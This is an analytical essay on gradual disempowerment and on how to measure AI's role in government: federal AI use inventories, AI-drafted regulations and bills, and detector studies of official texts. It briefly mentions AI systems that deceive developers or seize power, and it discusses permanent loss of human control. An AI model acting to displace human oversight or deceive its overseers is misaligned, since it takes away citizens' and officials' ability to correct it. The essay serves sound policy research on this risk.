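# Measuring how far AI systems take part in government decisions and what influence citizens keep

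## Why human influence over the state might need measuring

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in one small role after another, without a sudden takeover. Six researchers, led by Jan Kulveit, set out the idea in a long paper in January 2025 and condensed it for a machine-learning conference that July. The conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), warns of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems". Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerned systems that deceive their developers or seize power. Under gradual disempowerment, people could lose influence even though the systems may do roughly what their operators ask.

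Nobody has produced an accepted measure of how much law, regulation, administration and policy advice AI systems draft or decide, or of whether citizens still affect the outcome. The state should be one of the easier areas to check, because governments publish laws, keep records and hold elections.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

The argument starts from why states serve people. One reason is explicit influence, which people exercise by voting, answering public consultations and protesting to change what the government does. The other is implicit influence, which people can have without intending to. A state needs tax revenue, much of which comes from people's work. It also needs clerks to process claims, police to enforce orders and soldiers to fight. A government that lets its people get sick, or drives them to strike or emigrate, loses revenue and capacity regardless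 of who won the last election. Clerks and soldiers can also refuse an order or carry it out slowly, which limits what a leader can do with them.

AI weakens implicit influence directly. If AI systems come to do most of the work for which employers now pay wages, taxes will come mainly from the profits of the firms that own the systems, and the treasury will lose little when citizens are unhealthy or badly schooled. If software also handles the casework and machines do much of the policing, the officials who might have refused an order will no longer be there. Ministries adopt these tools because they are cheaper or faster, and a state that holds back risks falling behind its rivals, so all of this can happen even if no AI system has ambitions of its own.

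Explicit influence, such as voting, can survive formally while having less effect. Elections continue and politicians still sign the laws, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and AI systems carry out much of what is decided. Voters then choose between candidates who decide less. If the state does not need citizens' work, they also have less leverage when it ignores them. Much of the argument depends on this last claim, which assumes that voting rights rest partly on bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of influence in one domain can contribute to losses in another, because economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural shifts change how people vote and spend.

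The January paper uses rentier states, which live on oil revenue rather than taxes, as a present-day comparison. A government with oil income has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and so less reason to give them representation. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that such a state can also hire mercenaries to pacify its population. He was answering a commenter who thought the real reason ordinary people are treated well was the mass army, so that AI weapons matter more than AI labour. Kulveit replied that one form of power can partly be converted into another. He thinks modern armies could already put down much larger unrest than they do, and that economic power and culture help to restrain them. If he is right, no single resource, such as taxes or soldiers, is enough to measure implicit influence.

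Political scientists offer some support for the comparison with oil states. *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* (Sulots, 2026) reports a February 2026 seminar in which Lucan Way of the University of Toronto argued, with Russia as his main case, that autocracy becomes more likely when economic resources are concentrated in the state. It is less certain that autocracy becomes less likely when the state holds fewer resources. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) reports that human rights abuses rose in about half of autocracies after their economies opened, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal, although many economists had expected privatisation and open markets to free people from dependence on the state and so push autocracies towards democracy. Kaire's explanation is that leaders repressed outsiders to reassure the party officials and officers on whom they depended.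 Who holds the money therefore matters partly because of how it affects the elites around the ruler, and the size of the tax base would not be enough to predict how citizens fare. The comparison may also understate the problem, because an oil state still needs human clerks and soldiers and a heavily automated state might not.

The January paper describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though their lives may stay comfortable or even improve. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure their own basic interests, and the paper compares their position to that of cattle on an industrial farm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats even the comfortable version as an existential outcome if people have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring their influence. It represents human agency as a number between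 0 and 1, but only as conceptual shorthand. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect because income, health and satisfaction with public services could all look good while it happens.

### Indicators without a yardstick

Section 6.2.1 of the January paper names the political indicators that its authors would like someone to track:

- the complexity of legislation
- the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and security apparatuses
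- the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes

The paper's argument explains its choice of indicators. If people cannot read a law without AI, they can contest it only with AI's help. AI in the courts, the ministries and the police replaces people who might have refused to cooperate. Only the indicator for democratic mechanisms directly concerns citizens' influence, and it is also the vaguest. The paper gives no formulas or data for the indicators and sets no threshold for concern. It also acknowledges that there is no outside reference point for judging how much influence people have kept.

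It is tempting to fill the gap with whatever is easiest to count. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website built around the hypothesis, gathers indicators of the influence of AI over important social functions. That is a different thing from the influence of people, and one can rise without the other falling. At least four quantities need keeping apart:

- **use**: whether an office uses AI at all, which government registers try to record
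- **drafting**: how much of the office's text AI writes, which researchers estimate from published documents
- **deciding**: how often the AI system's output settles the matter, whoever signs it
- **responsiveness**: how far the decision changes with what citizens want

An invented example shows how they can differ. A transport ministry proposes a regulation limiting noise from night-time deliveries to 65 decibels. Three thousand residents and firms answer the consultation, most of them residents asking for less noise. The table gives three versions of what happens next.

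| | No AI | AI assists | AI recommends, minister signs unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting | 0% of the text | 70% of the text | 70% of the text |
| Deciding | Minister | Minister | AI system |
| Responsiveness | Limit falls to 60 | Limit falls to 60 | Limit stays at 65 |

In the middle column, an AI system sorts the responses and writes most of the regulation, but officials check the sorting, and the minister reads the objections and accepts them. The ministry uses AI more than before and has it draft more of the text, yet residents have exactly as much effect as they did before. The figures for AI use and drafting alone would not distinguish this ministry from the one in the right-hand column.

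Decisions can also be responsive to residents without being made by humans. An AI system that set the limit alone might weigh all three thousand responses more faithfully than tired officials would, and lower it to 60. Responsiveness is also much harder to observe than it appears in the table. The five-decibel drop can be attributed to the residents only if the ministry would have kept the limit at 65 had they wanted something else, and nobody can observe what the ministry would have done in that case.

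### Augmentation or displacement

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most existing proposals have the same problem. Adoption figures do not distinguish augmentation, in which AI helps people carry out their own decisions, from displacement, in which it removes their part in the decision. In the post's example, if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important, and many will see it as a gain.

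The post suggests reading adoption figures alongside interviews with people who use the systems and their reports of whether they feel disempowered. Researchers could also check whether people can still predict what a system will do, and test whether human overseers merely rubber-stamp its output. The post also considers formal definitions of power, but gives a reason for caution about them, which is that a person holding a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons is not very powerful. Voters could similarly keep every formal right without knowing what a given vote would bring about.

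Letting machines displace some human judgement may be worthwhile. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) notes that much research since the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book has found that statistical prediction outperforms human judgement in some domains. Collins has long argued for handing more decisions to machines, but sees a tension between that position and his worry about where it could lead. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a reader of the January paper, goes further and suggests that refusing to hand over control could itself be a grave mistake if AI systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what people want.

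The notes' point about quality is fair, but a decision can be good even if people can no longer change it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that AI taking over a task from people is not an existential concern in itself, but that permanently losing the means to revise the arrangement is. On that view, a benefits office that lets software assess claims has not disempowered anyone so long as claimants can appeal and parliament can scrap the system. A high figure for AI's part in deciding would be a reason to examine those powers, but would not by itself show that people had been disempowered.

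### The starting point

The January paper assumes that societal systems are at present "fairly aligned" with human preferences. A footnote clarifies that this means only that there is some alignment for AI to erode, not that existing systems are just or fully satisfy people's preferences. Critics can still question how much alignment there is, since wealth and power were concentrated long before ministries had language models. A majority of citizens in a liberal democracy today also cannot reliably get a particular company to switch off a particular data centre, because courts and legal protections stand in the way, some of them for good reason.

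The paper does not assume that popular control is normal either. Wiblin, introducing an interview with co-author David Duvenaud, summarizes its thesis as the idea that democracy might be a brief historical blip. The mechanism can operate even where a state already serves its people badly, since it can come to serve them worse. But if citizens had little influence to begin with, a further loss will be small and hard to measure.

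Measures of democracy also change a great deal for reasons other than AI. According to the 2026 report of V-Dem, a project that measures democracy around the world, 41% of the world's population live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian, and democracy has fallen back to levels not seen since 1978 (cited in Kaire). Researchers could therefore learn little about AI from a falling score for democratic effectiveness unless they could compare the state with its own past and separate the effect of AI from other causes of decline.

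### Who loses, and whether they resist

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no value, but disputes who would end up without power. It argues that only dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies, that they would have truthful AI advisers if the technical problem of alignment were solved, and that they would have strong reason to coordinate before losing control themselves. It therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. It guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either this outcome or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

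Duvenaud's historical comparison in the interview with Wiblin challenges this confidence. Kings once owned everything and held absolute power, but they ended as figureheads with very little freedom to act. The precedent is imperfect because civil war and execution contributed to this decline, as well as gradual change. The dispute matters less for measurement than it seems to, because citizens lose influence in both outcomes. But it does show that the share of decisions made by humans is an inadequate measure of citizens' influence, since that share could stay near 100% while the number of humans making the decisions became very small.

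*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, August 2026), a sociological critique, credits the gradual scenarios with bringing the economy, culture and politics into a debate that had been mostly about technology. Jedlička faults them for technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own momentum and society merely adjusts. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse and that the people in them are passive. He expects opposition, citing the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s and the Writers Guild of America's 2023 dispute over AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their labour protections, degrees of state control and AI rules differ, which makes a uniform worldwide slide unlikely.

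The point about divergence seems right, and it is an argument against any single global index. The point about resistance is weaker than the examples suggest. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and strikes work because employers need the strikers, which is leverage that AI could remove. His critique is strongest for the years in which people still have that leverage.

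Kulveit and his co-authors do not appear to have answered Jedlička directly. In an earlier exchange about a blog post from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, Kulveit rejected "complete technological determinism" because it denies that humanity could learn to coordinate better and choose its technologies. So he does not think the outcome is fixed, but the paper's scenario may still give resistance too little room. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out with little warning.

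## Government registers of AI use and what they leave out

Several governments publish registers of the AI systems their public bodies use. The US federal register, called an inventory, began with an executive order in December 2020. Congress later required it by law, and it has continued through two changes of administration.

### How an entry comes about

Agency staff write the entries themselves, following instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. For the latest round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave them until 22 December 2025 to submit and until 28 January 2026 to publish. Each entry covers a "use case", a specific situation in which an agency uses AI in its work. Staff describe the purpose and the system's outputs, name any vendor, and state whether the system is in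 development, on trial, in use or retired. If a use is high-impact and fully deployed, they must also report on safeguards, such as whether they tested the system beforehand and whether people can appeal against the outcome.

Agencies judge for themselves which uses are high-impact, based on whether the AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision or action. The Biden administration used a broader test, which covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. If a benefits officer refuses a claim partly because of an AI-generated fraud score, the agency could argue that the officer's own judgement was the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, objects in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than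 whether it is the principal basis.

The narrower test measures displacement poorly because an official who approves every recommendation still counts as the decision-maker. Agencies also have a reason to prefer it, since by April 2026 they had to apply minimum safeguards to certain high-impact uses or end them. In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had themselves assessed as not high-impact.

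The change of wording had only a modest effect on systems that were already listed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 entries from 2024 with entries from 2025 and found that 85% of those with the old risk label received the new one. Thirty-two lost their label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

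The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report any of their AI use. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. These exemptions exclude much of the security apparatus, one of the areas Kulveit and his co-authors wanted tracked, although the Justice and Homeland Security departments do report. Agencies can also withhold an entry from the public if the law allows it, but OMB forbids them to do so merely to avoid embarrassment.

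### The 2025 inventory

The completed inventory has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. Veterans Affairs has 215 of those, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. Brookings counts only 41 agencies with individual use cases. The other 15 may have had nothing to submit beyond a list of commercial products, like the US International Trade Commission (*2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases*, 2026).

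Only about half of the entries describe AI that an agency was using at the time. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818, which may be slightly too high. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction from OMB's data file, shows 1,040 deployed uses and 440 pilots, a total of 338 fewer. It also shows no stage of development for exactly 338 entries, so the higher count may include them.

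News reports put the increase in federal AI use cases since 2024 at either 105% or about 70%, depending on which 2024 total they use. The 105% figure is based on an early total of 1,757. The 70% figure is better because it includes late submissions, which had raised the total in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) to 2,133 by 23 January 2025.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
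|---|---|---|---|
| From the lower 2024 total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| From the total in January 2025 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| The same, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

Better reporting explains part of the remaining increase. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much. The agency had started to include research and development projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the total still rose by 51%, though some of that could also come from clearer instructions. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, thinks both better reporting and new uses contributed. Nobody has separated the two for the government as a whole, so even the 51% figure is not a reliable growth rate for AI use.

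### Incomplete entries

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventories for fiscal year 2022. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use they listed. The other 15 submitted incomplete or inaccurate data, in some cases omitting a use's stage of development.

Coverage has improved since then. Brookings counts 21 agencies with entries in 2023 and 41 in 2025, and OMB now merges the submissions into one standardised file. Information on safeguards is still poor, however. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the details OMB requires. The independent reconstruction found that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses had an established appeal process, while 71% had no answer in that field. Those two figures make the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because OMB requires an answer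 only for fully deployed uses, and a blank does not mean no appeal is possible.

Not every change has improved the registers. When several agencies revised their entries around the April 2026 deadline, some added detail but others removed the high-impact label. Friedler noted that Veterans Affairs published less about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024. Some agencies still do not keep the identification numbers that would let researchers follow a system from year to year.

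### Registers in other countries

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has been mandatory for central government departments since 2024, by policy rather than statute. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, with exemptions for reasons such as national security. The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022 with no legal duty to use it. Since 2019, Canada has required departments to publish impact assessments for systems that make or support administrative decisions, and it added a general AI register in November 2025. The British and Canadian requirements were designed mainly for decisions about members of the public, so a tool that helps officials write policy could easily fall outside them.

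Article 49 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public authorities to register their use of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that the public cannot see. Annex III includes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, and AI intended to influence how people vote, but not AI that drafts legislation. A ministry could therefore use a general-purpose language model to write a bill without registering that use.

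### Where drafting appears in the US inventory

US agencies must report AI drafting, but they can do so in a single line. OMB lists 20 common uses that an agency may report once for all its offices, including generating first drafts of documents, improving the quality of written text and summarising long reports.

The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* shows how little a register entry can reveal. Its entry for writing first drafts refers to chatbots and estimates the number of licences or users at 1,001 to 5,000. The Trade Commission's equivalent entry lists Microsoft's Copilot and gives a range of 1 to 100. Neither entry shows whether staff are drafting press releases or regulations, or how much of the AI text they keep.

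The Federal Reserve has a separate entry for a system that processes public comments on its proposals. The system can recommend redactions, match similar texts and analyse sentiment, and a person verifies its recommendations. It works directly on a channel of explicit influence, yet its entry is marked as not high-impact and its topic is "Other – Economic & Financial". Someone searching the inventory by topic for rulemaking would miss it. The topics shown in the independent reconstruction include neither rulemaking nor policy analysis, and there appears to be no government-wide count of such entries.

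The registers do include some policy work. FedScoop found that parts of the Department of Health and Human Services had reported tools for checking compliance with the president's orders. Two of them search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with orders against diversity programmes.

### Regulations drafted with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the previous month, a presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and "good enough" rules would be enough. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished.

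The 80% to 90% figure came from a sales pitch and was not measured. One employee recalled that the document produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the actual regulatory text. Two of the administration's technology officials also doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort. Even so, the report is good evidence that senior officials wanted AI to do most of the drafting.

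The inventory might never show this. Under OMB's instructions, the department could cover it with the collective line for first drafts unless it judged the use to be high-impact. The department could argue against that label by citing its *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), dated 26 August. The policy requires a qualified employee to review and validate any AI results used for a final action document, so the department can say that the employee's judgement is the principal basis. The policy also provides for deleting prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must separately file anything that counts as an official record. An auditor a year later might have little evidence of who wrote what.

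The employee's review is only useful if someone has time to do it. The Department of Transportation has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. Other departments face the same problem. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts make it "untenable" to keep a human in the AI loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

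A second case is SweetREX, an AI tool for cutting regulations. An associate at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, created the tool, and DOGE pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. It also estimated that the tool could review more than 100,000 public comments in 2.4 hours, compared with 36 hours for staff. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the assumptions behind that comparison were "wildly incorrect".

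According to the tool's reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), staff receive a spreadsheet in which each row is a section of a regulation. To change a proposed deletion, they explain why in a yellow cell, as they would to a colleague, and a language model works the explanation into the draft rule. In an email to HUD colleagues, apparently about the same tool, Langmack (2025) told them to treat the system's proposed eliminations as "the default case" and to note any disagreement and give a reason for it.

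HUD did not tell FedScoop whether it had deployed SweetREX, but the email suggests that staff reviewed at least one round of AI-generated proposals. Staff could object, but if they did nothing, the proposed deletion would stand, which gives the system considerable influence over the outcome even though humans remain formally in charge. The inventory is unlikely to show how much influence the system had because, as Brookings notes, it does not account for AI deployed through DOGE.

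Even a complete list of AI tools would not show which regulations they were used on. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected. As a result, people who might challenge a rule over improper use of AI do not know which rules to challenge, according to her abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Public Citizen (2026) opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but since agencies already use it, the group also proposes ways to limit the harm and stresses disclosure. A statement of AI use attached to each rule would address this gap better than a longer inventory, though it would still depend on agencies being honest.

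### Bills drafted with AI

The inventory covers federal agencies, so it does not show how Congress uses AI. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by Politico, which interviewed eight current and former officials with experience of the House Office of Legislative Counsel. The office's lawyers draft bills from members' ideas. Congressional staff and outside groups now send them text written with Claude and ChatGPT, and one person who has advised the office said fixing this text takes longer than starting from scratch. Four congressional staffers said using AI for drafting was becoming routine.

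These accounts show that AI-drafted bills are arriving, but not how many. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), but its published workload figures do not separate out those that began with AI. A register for Congress would help only partly, since it would not normally cover a lobby group that drafts a bill with AI and hands it to a member.

Most of what is known about AI use in drafting individual bills comes from legislators who volunteered the information. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) lists three, including Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona representative who used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. AI use in policy advice can be even harder to trace. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced criticism in October 2026 for citing Gemini to support his position on who may attend cabinet meetings, and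 people knew he had used it only because he mentioned it himself.

NPR reports that Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026. Despite its headline, the proposal would not ban AI from drafting. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, but it could not replace human decision-making, and a law made in breach of the rule would be invalid. The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both houses and then voter approval.

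Krell's distinction is close to the one between augmentation and displacement, and it is the right one to aim for. But she did not explain how to tell whether AI had replaced a human decision. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that such a rule needs to be precise about what it forbids. It also matters what AI is replacing. Lobbyists already write bills that legislators adopt with few changes, so a bill drafted by a chatbot does not necessarily displace the legislator's own work.

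### Counting systems

The number of AI systems in a register is a poor guide to how much work is done with them. Eric Ueland of OMB said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, mostly the largest ones, had reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A chatbot used for drafting across an entire agency can be a single entry in its inventory, while NASA's mostly experimental projects take up 425 entries. If an agency replaced ten specialised tools with one chatbot, its count would fall even if AI now wrote most of its documents.

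The user numbers on the common-use lists help a little, but someone who opens Copilot once a month counts the same as someone who drafts everything with it. To estimate AI's share of the work, researchers would need to know how many documents or decisions each system handled and how many the office produced in total, but OMB's form has no fields for either figure.

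## What published laws and official texts reveal

Language models tend to leave statistical traces in the text they produce, so outsiders can estimate how much of a government's published text comes from AI. Unlike registers, these estimates don't depend on what officials choose to report.

Researchers choose a series of documents, such as a ministry's press releases, and score each one with an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote or heavily edited a text. They then score similar documents from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hardly any officials used language models before that date, so the share of older documents that the detector flags approximates its false-positive rate. Finally, the researchers correct the recent figures for false positives and for AI-written texts that the detector misses.

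### Ten government sources

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) applies Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, to 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources. The documents date from 2021 and from January 2024 to April 2026. Pangram splits each document into segments and returns the fraction of the text that it classes as AI-generated. In 2021 the average was 0.00 for nine sources and 0.01 for the tenth. By 2026 it had reached 0.05 for the American sources (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for the Chinese ones (0.02 to 0.12). These intervals overlap so much that the study gives little reason to think either government uses AI more than the other.

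| Source | Documents, 2026 | Mean fraction flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, Chinese army newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Chinese science ministry (work briefings) | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review*, US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| DARPA, US defence research agency (news) | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
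| US Federal Register (AI-related documents) | 86 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Chinese State Council documents | 19 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Chinese official policy commentary | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Other Chinese ministry documents | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| White House science office (news) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Only the first four sources show a statistically significant signal, and they consist largely of writing about government. *Military Review* publishes essays, mostly by serving officers and defence researchers, with a disclaimer that the views are their own. Atkinson and O'Bryan think the Chinese signal is closer to policymaking, because the Cyberspace Administration writes many of China's AI rules. But their sample from that agency combines eleven sections of its website, including news and commentary, and the fully flagged example they print is an article praising a new policy.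 The State Council's documents score almost zero, so on this evidence China's formal policy documents look much like America's.

The lack of a signal in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, does not contradict the reports that officials planned to draft regulations with AI. The sample includes only documents that mention AI or a related term, so it would miss most transport rules. It also ends in April 2026, which is early for rules drafted that year. The researchers cut every document at 50,000 characters, so they did not examine the later parts of 123 of the 386 Federal Register documents. Pangram did flag 51% of one notice, an April 2026 document from the Department of Health and Human Services about reorganising its information office.

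The White House interval of 0.00 to 0.00 comes from only five documents, too few to justify such precision. Even if AI had written 45% of all such documents, a random sample of five would contain no AI-written documents about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The pooled American figure also weights each source equally, so those five documents count as much as the 86 from the Federal Register.

Pangram part-funded the study, so a check with a second detector is useful. The near-zero results for 2021 suggest that Pangram produces few false positives, but they don't measure how much AI text it misses. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, of which Pangram had classed 500 as AI-written. GPTZero flagged 402, about a fifth fewer, even with its "mixed" label counted as AI. The two detectors agreed on 88%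 of the articles.

One advantage of this method is that it can cover the Defense Department, which is exempt from the federal inventory. *Military Review* and DARPA both belong to the department.

### British statements and Swedish motions

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built a detector whose workings anyone can inspect. They applied it to 4,209 of British ministers' written statements to Parliament and 13,565 motions, or proposals, by members of the Swedish parliament.

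The detector was trained on 1,400 older texts from each parliament and on AI versions of them, which language models wrote from summaries by Google's Gemini. Every word and two-word phrase gets a weight. If it appears *a* times in the AI texts and *h* times in the human ones, its starting weight is (*a* − *h*)/(*a* + *h*), so a phrase with 30 AI uses and 10 human uses starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce errors. The detector adds up the weights in a new text, plus a constant, and flags the text if the total is zero or more. "United Kingdom" raises the total and "UK" lowers it, because the human writers preferred the abbreviation.

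The researchers scored each text as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph:

| | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| UK, January–April 2026 | 2.12% | 15.45% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 session | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 session (to April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

These increases are good evidence that AI use has grown in both parliaments. However, the exact British figure for whole texts is uncertain. It was still only 0.23% in 2025, and the jump in 2026 probably comes from five or six statements, judging by the number ministers issue in a normal year. The paragraph figure is more convincing because it rose every year.

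Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for chatbot names and terms such as "language model", read the matches, and found no disclosure of AI use. Their search terms were English, so they could have missed a disclosure worded entirely in Swedish. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents, but its guidelines are not binding.

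### Correcting for the detector's errors

The share of texts a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. Let *p* be the true share, *r* the flagged share and *f* the false-positive rate. Let *s* be the sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches. The flagged texts are the AI texts it catches plus the human texts it flags by mistake:

*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

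Solving for the true share gives:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out the derivation.

For the British paragraph figures, *r* is 0.1545 in 2026, and the 2021 result supplies an *f* of 0.0235. Nobody has measured *s* for real ministerial statements, so the values below are assumptions:

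| True share, UK, 2026 | If *s* = 0.9 | If *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with at least one AI paragraph | 15% | 27% |
| Statements written mostly by AI | 2% | 4% |

The false-positive rate, *f*, matters less here. The detector flagged a paragraph in 3.51% of statements in 2022, although ChatGPT was released at the end of that year. Using this rate as *f* lowers the 15% estimate only to 14%. A bigger worry is that *f* may have risen since then, because officials who read a lot of AI text could pick up its phrases.

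Sensitivity can vary widely. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram on abstracts of academic papers. It caught about 97% of those that Gemini wrote from the full article, and 64% to 80% of existing abstracts that Gemini only polished. After the researchers ran the AI versions through a "humanizer", software that rewords text to evade detection, it caught fewer than 4%. If *s* were 0.04 for the British statements, the formula would put the true share at almost 800%, which is impossible. The correction becomes useless as *s* approaches *f*, and fails completely when they are equal.

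### One paragraph or a whole document

The 15% and 2% estimates are both for British statements in 2026, and they differ because they count different things. The 15% estimate includes a statement of a dozen paragraphs with a single AI paragraph, while the 2% estimate includes only statements dominated by AI-like wording. Atkinson and O'Bryan instead measure the average fraction of text flagged.

Suppose a ministry publishes ten statements of ten paragraphs each, and AI writes one paragraph in every statement. AI has written 10% of the text, but every statement contains AI text and none is mostly AI-written. If AI instead writes one whole statement and nothing else, it has still written 10% of the text, but only 10% of the statements contain AI text and 10% are mostly AI-written.

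Sweden has a higher share of flagged texts than Britain when the detector scores whole documents, but a lower share when it scores paragraphs. Perhaps Swedish members of parliament have AI write complete motions while British officials use it for passages, but nobody has tested this. Suvanto and colleagues caution against comparing the two countries because AI text may be easier to detect in one language than in the other.

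Counting a statement whenever any of its paragraphs is flagged also increases false positives. If a detector wrongly flags 0.2% of human paragraphs, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one paragraph in about 2.4% of human-written twelve-paragraph statements (1 − 0.998¹²). In its first tests, the British detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of human paragraphs. On the same assumption, it would flag almost half of human-written ten-paragraph statements. The researchers therefore ignored paragraphs that were very short or whose scores were close to zero.

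*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found the same problem with commercial detectors. Their false-positive rates were low for single essays labelled "AI", but higher per applicant, because each applicant submits several essays. The rates were also much higher when the "mixed" label counted as AI use.

### What a detector can miss or confuse

Simple rewording may not be enough to escape detection. Suvanto and colleagues replaced several words in one AI-generated paragraph with synonyms, which lowered its score from 13.6 to 2.9, still above the cut-off. An online humanizer barely changed the score. Asking Gemini to make the text sound more human did work, though the result was much shorter. Officials have little reason to go to this trouble now, but they might if journalists began ranking ministries by their scores.

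Language and genre affect the results too. Pangram's maker reports good performance in Chinese, but little independent evidence supports this. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts in their published form. Much of that gap may reflect real differences in AI use, since Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013–15. But when abstracts had been polished with AI, Pangram caught 92% in theology and only 74% in chemistry. Two ministries that use AI equally could therefore get different scores just because they write about different subjects, such as culture and chemicals.

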